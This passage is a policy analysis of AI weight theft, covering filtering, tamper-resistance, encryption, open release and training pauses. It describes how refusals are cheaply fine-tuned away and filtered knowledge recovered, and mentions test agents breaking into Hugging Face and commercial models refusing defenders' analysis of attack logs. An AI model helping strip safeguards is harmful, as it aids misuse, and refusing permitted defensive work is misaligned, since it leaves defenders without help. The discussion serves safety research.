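The risk also depends on what an intruder gets. The forum group could use the model, but no report suggests that it got the weights. Partners can use the model through the developer's servers without holding a copy of the weights, and the developer can close an account that it finds has been misused. An intruder could still collect the model's answers for distillation, or look for lists of flaws that partners had found but not yet fixed. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to the people who could fix them. Anyone who stole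 a list of those flaws could begin attacking without the model, so Anthropic and its partners need to guard such lists as carefully as the weights.

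## Safeguards meant to survive theft

Patches and backups limit what an attacker can do with a stolen model, but they don't make the model itself less capable. A developer can also try to alter the weights before any theft so that they are less useful to a thief. Most research on this concerns open-weight models, because a company that publishes weights knows that strangers will modify them. A thief can do anything those strangers can, so the results largely apply to stolen models too. But a company that publishes a weakened version can keep the full one private, and a thief will take the best version he can find.

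### The controls a thief leaves behind

A stolen copy runs without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. It keeps its refusals, but they are cheap to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers broke down the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in later models. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general ability. In every model, including the five with extra defences, at least one attack raised the harmfulness of the answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

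Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge intact, so some researchers have tried to build models that couldn't give useful answers to harmful requests even without refusals.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model gets its facts from its training text, so the most direct method is to remove the dangerous text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology relevant to weapons. They used about 24,000 scientific documents to compile a list of telltale terms. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A milder version used a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) to check some of the removed documents and restore those it classified as harmless.

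Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), some on a full set of text and some on the same set with material about weapons-related biology filtered out. On the harder form of a test of that biology, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the models trained on all the text.

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by retraining the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

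Filtering stopped working when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, because the filtered models could still understand a biology paper. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, did prevent the models from using the passage. But no model withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when the information is so easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is combining twenty papers, where a capable model would help most.

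These models are tiny compared with frontier models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and phrases, so a useful document with one dangerous paragraph could stay in the training data. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size.

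Larger models, however, needed less retraining, as a proportion of their original training, to recover the medical knowledge. Filtering was still much harder to undo than unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, undoing the best filter took retraining on 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method.

Partly filtering a model's training data may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology.

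### Training a model to resist retraining

Another approach leaves the training text unchanged and tries to make the finished model hard to alter. The best-known early example is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa and colleagues (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model for harmful uses, measures how well the attack works, and adjusts the weights to make it less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues hoped that real attackers would then fail too.

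Qi and colleagues tested TAR and a similar method later that year. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes as small as a different random seed, training schedule or dataset could overturn the original conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was computationally demanding and delicate, and had damaged unrelated abilities in earlier tests.

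Newer methods have the same difficulty. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 of them, 12 of which date from 2025 or later. Some try to stop harmful retraining from working. Others let it work but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Each is designed for an attacker with particular limits, such as one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains only briefly, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits.

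Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and attacked each combination by simply training it further, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the highest speed, the six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attacker got harmful answers only by damaging the model's general ability.

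If an attempt to remove the safeguards ruins the model, the thief loses only one training run, because he still has the original file and can try again with different settings. The developer can't revise its defence after the theft. The evidence so far suggests that these methods only delay a thief for an unknown time, which is probably short if the thief is well funded.

### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

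Filtering separates dangerous text from harmless text only crudely. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering also withholds dangerous knowledge from all of a model's users, including vaccine researchers.

Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model learn the sensitive material in a small, reserved share of its parameters, which the developer erases after training by setting them to zero. During training, texts labelled "biology" can change only the reserved parameters. For texts clearly about something else, the method switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled biology texts also tend to change the reserved parameters, so the method tolerates some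 labelling errors.

With this safeguard, a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia needed 92 million tokens of retraining to recover the removed biology knowledge. Recovery took the same amount of retraining after strict filtering, but only 13 million tokens after a leading unlearning method. The safeguard slowed the learning of everything else by 6 per cent.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models of up to 5 billion parameters with a separate module for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer can switch modules on and off to serve a virologist and a schoolchild from the same model. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject, and the effect on the removed subject grew with the size of the model. But their simulated attacker had only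 about half a million tokens to retrain with. They say an attacker with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the ability, and that the same is true of models trained on filtered data.

Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a finished mixture-of-experts model, a common type that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". They find the experts whose use rises most when the text is hazardous instead of general, and copy them. They train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on everything else, then remove the copies. On a four-option test of weapons-related biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent, one model's score fell from about 83 per cent to 32. After ordinary retraining on 250 million tokens, its score rose only to 43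 per cent, while the score of a model treated with the best competing method rose from 44 to 78. That retraining used general text, but a thief who wanted to restore the biology knowledge would choose texts on that subject.

Theft creates a problem for this approach that open release does not. Jin and colleagues publish the reduced model and keep the full one for authorised users. If a developer does the same and stores the full model on its servers, a spy can steal it. The method therefore helps against theft only if the developer deletes the sensitive part or keeps it somewhere much safer than the rest.

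Storing the sensitive part of a model separately might be practical because that part is small. In one of Roland and colleagues' models, each module was about 6 per cent of the size of the whole. A developer could keep such a module on a few isolated machines and let only vetted biologists use it there. But a small file is easier to smuggle out than a large one, and anyone who sees it stored separately will know what it is for.

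### Tying the weights to a chip or a key

Hardware protection aims to make a stolen copy of the weights unreadable without changing the model itself. The developer encrypts the weights and runs the model on chips with a sealed area that even the machine's administrators cannot look into. Such a chip first proves to a remote server that it is genuine and runs approved software. The server then sends it the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the sealed area. A spy who copies the file from a disk gets only scrambled data. Kerckhoffs wanted an army to be able to lose its equipment and still keep its secrets, and encryption makes this possible for weights as long as the key stays safe.

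Encryption protects the weights only if the thief cannot bribe or impersonate the people who control the key, find a flaw in the chip, or get physical access to it in the data centre or on its way there from the factory. The thief must also not find an unencrypted copy, such as one that a research team made for an experiment. A criminal gang might well fail at all of these, but a leading intelligence service has experience with all of them. If it succeeds once, it has unencrypted weights that will run on any suitable chips, and changing the key no longer helps.

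Someone who assumes that a state already has readable weights can't rely on this method, because in that case the method has already failed. It is better classed as weight protection, which lowers the chance of theft, than as a safeguard that survives theft.

Gomes favours building controls into the chips themselves, so that they report what they are running or limit large unapproved jobs. These controls could hinder a thief who already has the weights, but only if he needs chips that have them. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older chips that lack the controls. He also describes a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. A state that already has enough uncontrolled chips, or makes its own, could still run the model.

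### Testing what a thief could get

A developer can estimate how much its safeguards would matter if its model were stolen by modifying the model as a thief might. It removes the refusals, trains the model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result.

Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not have built such a model independently. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems from specialist datasets, some of which they built for the purpose. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

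The biology training worked, partly because the model no longer refused requests. But the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI calls "High" risk. The hacking training made little difference, and the model never completed an attack in simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI then published the weights.

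The result no longer describes frontier models, since OpenAI's best models of late 2026 broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The method is still useful for models that a company keeps to itself. Retraining a model can bring out more of its capabilities than testing it with the safeguards switched off, so it gives a better idea of *L*, the loss from a theft.

Such a test can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Another attacker may have better data or a better idea, and attackers' tools will improve while the stolen file stays the same. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the biology texts that had been filtered out, though they say this might have raised the scores. They also assumed an attacker weaker than a state that can train large models itself. The test also produces a file more dangerous than the original, and the developer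 has to delete it or guard it at least as well.

### What a state could still do

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the model's original training data, and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is not very much, and that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The test and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

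That obstacle could stop a small group but would hardly delay a government that has its own virologists and classified archives. Filtering is therefore least effective against the kind of thief these strategies assume. It may help more if the state's copy leaks to criminals or the state gives it to an ally, because those recipients might lack the data and skill to restore what is missing. But if the state has already restored it, they get the restored version.

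Hacking skill is harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge, because there is no small, separate body of text to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from few documents, and they found that it does not reliably prevent general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Much of hacking is reading code, noticing what is wrong with it and working through a long plan. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, Wallace and colleagues mostly saw it mismanage its time, misuse its tools or give up too early. Developers will fix those faults anyway to sell better programming assistants. General training also made Claude Mythos Preview good at finding flaws.

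Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects and measured how well a model predicts the text of security papers. Jin and colleagues also tried their method on cybersecurity, using a test of security knowledge. Neither evaluation tested whether a model could break into a network. A model without security knowledge would start at a disadvantage, but if it is good at programming, it can learn a lot from a manual that the thief puts in the prompt.

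Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would remove only the dangerous subject from a stolen model, because researchers count a method as successful when it leaves everything else intact. Jin and colleagues, for instance, report as a success that one model's score on a broad test of knowledge changed by less than three points. A rival state that steals this model can still use it to write software, translate intercepted messages, design equipment and speed up its own AI research. Such safeguards therefore offer almost nothing to anyone who fears theft mainly because of competition between states.

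### Dividing the safety budget

Money spent on guarding weights lowers *p*, the chance of theft, and money spent on changing the model itself lowers *L*, the loss if it is stolen. In the earlier example, *V* = 10, *L* = 40 and *p* = 40 per cent, so the model is worth −6 and the developer should not build it. If 10 of the 40 comes from dangerous biology, 10 from hacking and 20 from a rival's use of general ability, a perfect biology filter would lower *L* to 30 and raise the model's value to −2. Better security that lowered *p* to 30 per cent would raise the value by the same amount. The two together would cut the average loss, *pL*, to 9 and raise the value to 1, making the model worth building. But if a state could restore half of the biology, the filter would lower *L* only to 35, and the model's value would be −0.5 even with the better security.

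The cost of shaping what the weights contain is partly known. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83 per cent of the training compute. On a $200 million training run, roughly the figure RAND cited for Gemini Ultra, that would be about $1.7 million. The share would probably be smaller for a large model, since the work of sorting a document doesn't grow with the size of the model trained on it. A 6 per cent slowdown like the one Shilov and colleagues measured would cost about $12 million on the same run. These sums leave out staff and the value of harmless text that the filter removes by mistake, and percentages measured on small models may not hold at the frontier.

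The expert survey by Gekker and colleagues ranks measures for protecting weights but does not estimate their prices. Participants ranked running models inside sealed hardware fourth in importance among all AI security priorities, and storing weights in a tamper-proof module eighth. Neither measure made the top six for cost-effectiveness, which included a shared library of security guidance, standards for simulated attacks and incident response plans. Experts may therefore consider a measure very important and still expect cheaper ones to achieve more per dollar.

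A proper comparison would require estimating how much a million dollars spent on security would lower the chance that a state steals the weights, and how much harm the same million would prevent after a theft if spent on filtering. None of these studies estimates either. The filtering experiments measure resistance in tokens of retraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well how the effort needed to assemble dangerous data relates to what an attacker gains from it.

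Even so, the costs and limits suggest a rough order of priority. Thorough filtering of weapons-related biology looks worthwhile for almost any developer, because it adds little to the cost of training and also helps against customers who get around the model's refusals. The developer has to decide on it before training starts, since removing knowledge afterwards has mostly worked worse. Worst-case tests are also worthwhile, because without them the developer has little idea of *L*. Training a model to resist retraining deserves research money, but no developer should take a bigger risk because of it yet.

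Most of the remaining money should go to guarding the weights, the only one of these measures that also keeps the model's hacking skill and general ability from a thief. But a developer convinced that more security would barely change *p* would do better to spend it on preparing defenders than on tamper resistance, because a repaired flaw in a power grid stays repaired however long the thief trains the stolen model.

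## The case for open release because rivals will have the weights anyway

Some people see little reason to keep model weights secret if hostile states will get them however much a developer spends on guarding them. They would publish the weights so that allies, small firms and researchers have them too.

### The argument in 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this case in a July 2024 essay announcing Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published. The South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* quoted his reply to people who wanted closed models to deny China access, which was that this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He called America's adversaries "great at espionage" and thought it fairly easy to steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He argued that a world of closed models would leave the best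 ones to a handful of large companies and the states that stole from them.

In March 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the AI laboratories were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", open to a modern version of the spies who took atomic secrets from Los Alamos (Fortune, 2024). His stated conclusion was that the government must nationalise OpenAI, which is nearly the opposite of releasing the weights. But he based it on a comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project that he may not have accepted himself. In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which New Savanna's *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024) transcribed the same month, he defended open-source AI as good for national security.

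Together, the two men's remarks suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Capable hostile states can take the weights of closed models.
2. Secrecy therefore denies the weights only to those who can't or won't steal them, such as allies, small firms and researchers.
3. These people would do a lot of good with the weights, including defending themselves against the states that stole them.
4. Once those states have the weights, giving them to everyone else adds little harm.

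The last premise gets the least attention, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Where the two men stand now

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues for a balance of power. He writes that one person with a superhuman hacking model could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to make all their systems safer. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake and that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" models. He also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as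 Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

Meta published the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. Having such thresholds implies that some models should stay private, and Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain on its own servers, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could already download. So Meta has released a model that probably adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere, while keeping back the kind a spy would most want. Its reasons may be as much commercial as anything else.

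Andreessen's firm still argues that secrecy is futile. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen's partner claims that keeping secrets "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Nationality is poor evidence of spying. The firm also has a financial interest in the policy because it invests in AI companies.

### What secrecy costs thieves and defenders

There is decent evidence that hostile states can steal the weights. War on the Rocks describes an April 2025 report in which Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to weights and architectures. This judgement is not proof, but it fits the reported security ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, a theft takes time and may fail, and the thief has to repeat it for every new model. If a developer publishes its weights, the same state is certain to get each model on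 the day of release.

Secrecy also harms allies and small firms less than the 2024 essay implied, because they can rent most closed models over the internet. But they can't alter those models, run them privately or use abilities that the developer has blocked, which can matter a great deal in an emergency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves.

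This is good evidence that defenders need a model they control, but weaker evidence for publishing one. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy, or that providers could give them special access during an attack.

Publishing the weights may also not help the defenders who need help most. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 AI chips, which a small hospital won't have. Muse Spark Open needs only two desktop Apple computers, but criminals can buy those too. Defenders who can run a model still have to test and install fixes, which was the slow part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

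Andreessen told Cowen that security is very hard without open source, and Zuckerberg makes a similar comparison with open-source software, where strangers can read the code, find a flaw and fix it for everyone. Nobody can yet read model weights that way. A published hacking model can help people find flaws in other software, and Zuckerberg may be right that this makes systems safer in the long run, but attackers get the model on the same day. He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers and, in some cases, more advanced models, but they can have more advanced models only if somebody withholds those models from attackers.

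### From the best-resourced states to everyone

The weakest step in the argument is from "the best-resourced states will have the weights" to "everyone may as well have them". Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly at or just below SL3, which is enough to keep out most criminal syndicates but not a leading state. If so, a ransomware gang or the spies of a poor state would probably often fail to steal the weights, and publishing them would remove the security that stops them.

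These groups would also use the model differently. A state that steals weights for espionage wants to stay hidden and has to consider retaliation. A ransomware gang wants as many paying victims as it can find, and a terrorist group may want deaths. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The finding shows that criminals use published models, but not how many of these attacks would have failed without one.

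A state might pass its stolen copy to criminals or lose it to them. More often, criminals get comparable capabilities when public models catch up, which has recently taken months. Withholding the weights therefore delays most criminals' access to these capabilities but rarely prevents it.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey tries to work out what such delays are worth by modelling three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states, can steal the weights or find a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same purpose. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders work in many separate organisations and often lack a state's means of getting the weights or a substitute.

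If the developer keeps control of the weights, states and defenders each obtain a substitute at a steady yearly rate, λ, and so wait 1/λ years on average. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for states and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Whenever the states' rate is higher, withholding the weights gives states more time with the capability than defenders get.

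The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, which after one year is 61 per cent for the state and 50 per cent for defenders. Immediate publication raises both to 100 per cent, a gain of 39 percentage points for the state and 50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers with no other route gain the most, nearly 100 points, but the argument from theft leaves them out.

To compare publication with control, let *H* be the total harm the state would do if it had the model from the first day. Let *N* be the net value of everything else that publication changes: the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus the extra harm from opportunistic attackers and the cost of never being able to recall the weights. Later harm counts for less, at a yearly discount rate ρ. In the simplest version of Commey's model, withholding is better when

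*N* < *H* × ρ/(λ + ρ),

where λ is the state's rate. The fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) is the share of the state's harm that withholding avoids by delaying it. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and a λ of 0.95, the share is 27 per cent. If *H* is 100 and *N* is 20, the delay saves 27 and the developer should withhold. If the state needs only three months on average, λ is 4, the delay saves 8, and the developer should publish.

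Faster theft shrinks the right-hand side towards zero, but it doesn't change *N*. If *N* is −5, because publication would enable many criminals, the developer should withhold even when the state already has the weights. Commey also treats that case separately, and there publication is better only if the gains to defenders and other users exceed the added misuse and the lasting harm from giving up recall.

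A fuller version of the model compares four policies, first at the illustrative values and then across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs:

| Policy | Welfare at the illustrative values | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen defenders, then publication | −1.07 | 31% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Publication with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

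Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access did best in 8 per cent of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32 per cent when they were wide. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more than the speed of the state. Controlled access did best in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38 per cent in the highest. Its share fell only from 25 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range for the state's speed to 13 per cent in the fastest.

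Early access helps only if defenders finish their work in time. If they take two years on average to put protection in place and the state takes three months to get a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, that each group's rate stays constant, and that one group's success doesn't help another. The last assumption would be wrong if a state leaked its copy to criminals. Commey also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, although outsiders did get into Mythos Preview. The gain of nearly 100 points for opportunistic attackers is too high if public models catch up within a year, because publication would then give those attackers access only some months earlier. The model starts after development has finished, so it doesn't cover whether publication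 helps a rival build its next system.

### Where people go when access closes

*The Open-Weight Paradox* examines how restricting open weights affects the people who lose access. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those countries offer the chips that AI needs. For most other governments, downloading trained weights is one of the few practical ways to have a model of their own. If rich countries block these downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk might not fall.

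Part of the evidence for this case is a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. People get around a ban when a similar product is easy to find. But when a frontier model has no public equal, people who can't get it have to settle for a worse one, so the survey is weak evidence against withholding such a model.

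Gomes would also attach conditions to release. The paper would allow wide distribution of weights with controls built into chips, and one of its proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent unauthorised copying. That rule is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a frontier model's weights.

### China's proposed export ban

Gomes argues that no single country can do much to contain the spread of open-weight models. The best evidence for this has been the steady supply of strong open-weight models from China since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. That supply looked less certain by the autumn of 2026. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson add that the draft could also restrict the overseas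 deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

Some developers changed their releases while the ban was still a draft. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and launched the newest version of its flagship, Qwen, without releasing the weights, although Qwen had been one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world.

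Their motives are probably mixed. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers have to rent.

Whatever the motives, the changes weaken the claim that nobody can stop diffusion. Few companies can train a model near the frontier, and if most of them hold back weights or dangerous abilities, criminals have to wait longer to get them. But nobody can recall the weights that Chinese companies have already published, and further training can restore some of the abilities that developers remove. The government may also drop or soften the draft.

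An export ban would not stop a state from stealing weights, and Chinese agencies might still use full versions of models that foreigners can't download. The gap between the leading states and everyone else would then widen. Defenders abroad could lose access to newer models of the kind Hugging Face relied on, so an American replacement would be more valuable to them, but also to criminals. Muse Spark Open probably gave criminals little, because Kimi K3 was already available, but an open American model well ahead of anything from China would give them capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

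## Not training what a developer cannot secure

Patching, filtering and open release are all strategies for models that will be built. A developer can also decide not to build a model. On this view, a developer shouldn't train a model that would be intolerable in a rival's hands if it can't keep the weights from that rival.

How much the rule forbids depends on which attackers the developer must keep out. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly lack security that would stop a leading state's top-priority operation, and Thiergart's task force hoped to make such security available by 2028. A company that took the rule literally would have to delay training its most dangerous models for more than a year, and perhaps much longer. If it only had to keep out criminal gangs, it could probably train them now.

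### Withholding release, use or training

A developer can hold a model back by not offering it to customers, by also restricting how its own staff use it, or by not training it at all. Only the last option leaves no weights for a spy to steal.

Withholding a trained model from release leaves its weights open to theft and makes a stolen copy more valuable for as long as the delay lasts. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The delay kept the model from most criminals while Anthropic's partners looked for software flaws. But the weights already existed, and a state that stole them in February would have had months with a model that few others could use.

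Restricting internal use lowers the chance of theft, because a spy has fewer ways to reach the weights if fewer people and machines handle them. But the restriction may come too late, since a spy may have copied the weights during training. Developers regularly save unfinished versions of a model so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault, and a late version may be nearly as useful as the final one. Deleting every version would help only if nobody had taken a copy, and it would waste the money spent on training.

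Refusing to train a model avoids these problems only for that model. The developer's older models and training methods can still be stolen, and a rival with enough chips could use those methods to build the model the developer declined to train.

Refusing to train is also the hardest option to apply, because the developer must decide before it has a model to test. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a company that finds a certain dangerous capability, or "tripwire", in a model must delay deployment or development if it lacks particular protections. One suggested test is whether the model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A company can run that test only on a model it has trained, so it may learn that it needs better security only after it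 has weights that could be stolen.

That could have happened at Anthropic in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report, says that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. The company tested it for almost a week, decided that it was less capable than they had feared and released it slightly late. If the tests had confirmed the fears, Anthropic's rules called for protecting the already trained model more strongly and blocking dangerous answers, or else for weakening the model or postponing its release.

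To act earlier, a developer must either forecast a model's capabilities or require better security for each new generation regardless of capability. The second option is simpler, but it will sometimes delay a model that would have been harmless.

### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties protections to a model's capabilities. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes it as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company has strong enough safety measures. The original policy also covered training: Anthropic undertook to pause scaling if it couldn't meet the requirements for the next level. For models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, the policy required security that would make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive for states. It did not require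 Anthropic to be able to stop a determined state in order to train such models.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reportedly made the change to avoid slowing development.

There is a reasonable case for the change. The highest level of security probably needs government help, so a company that promised to wait for it would depend partly on others to act, while competitors that had made no such promise could carry on. But Anthropic may seldom meet the new condition. Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the revised policy requires little restraint when the race is that close.

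OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI usually determines a model's level by testing it, so this framework's requirements, too, can take effect when a spy could already copy the model's weights.

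### The Astra pause and Anthropic's delay

OpenAI came close to that point in the summer of 2026. Reuters reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The pause restricted work on an existing model. It may have made the weights harder to steal, but it left them in place.

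Anthropic's delay in the autumn came at an earlier stage of a model's development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. One was to move the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, so there are no new weights to steal until it starts.

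*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announces the delay to pretraining. He writes that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", where alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The delay is to last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

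Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Amodei expects this research to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay appeared.

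Anthropic says it is using the time to make theft harder. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

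The 18,000 fixes show that the company looked thoroughly, but also that it had trained earlier models on systems with thousands of weaknesses. Readers can't tell from the count how many of those weaknesses could have led a spy to the weights. They also can't tell whether the new standard is meant to stop a state from stealing the weights or only to make theft harder, because the paragraph announcing the delay doesn't specify a security level.

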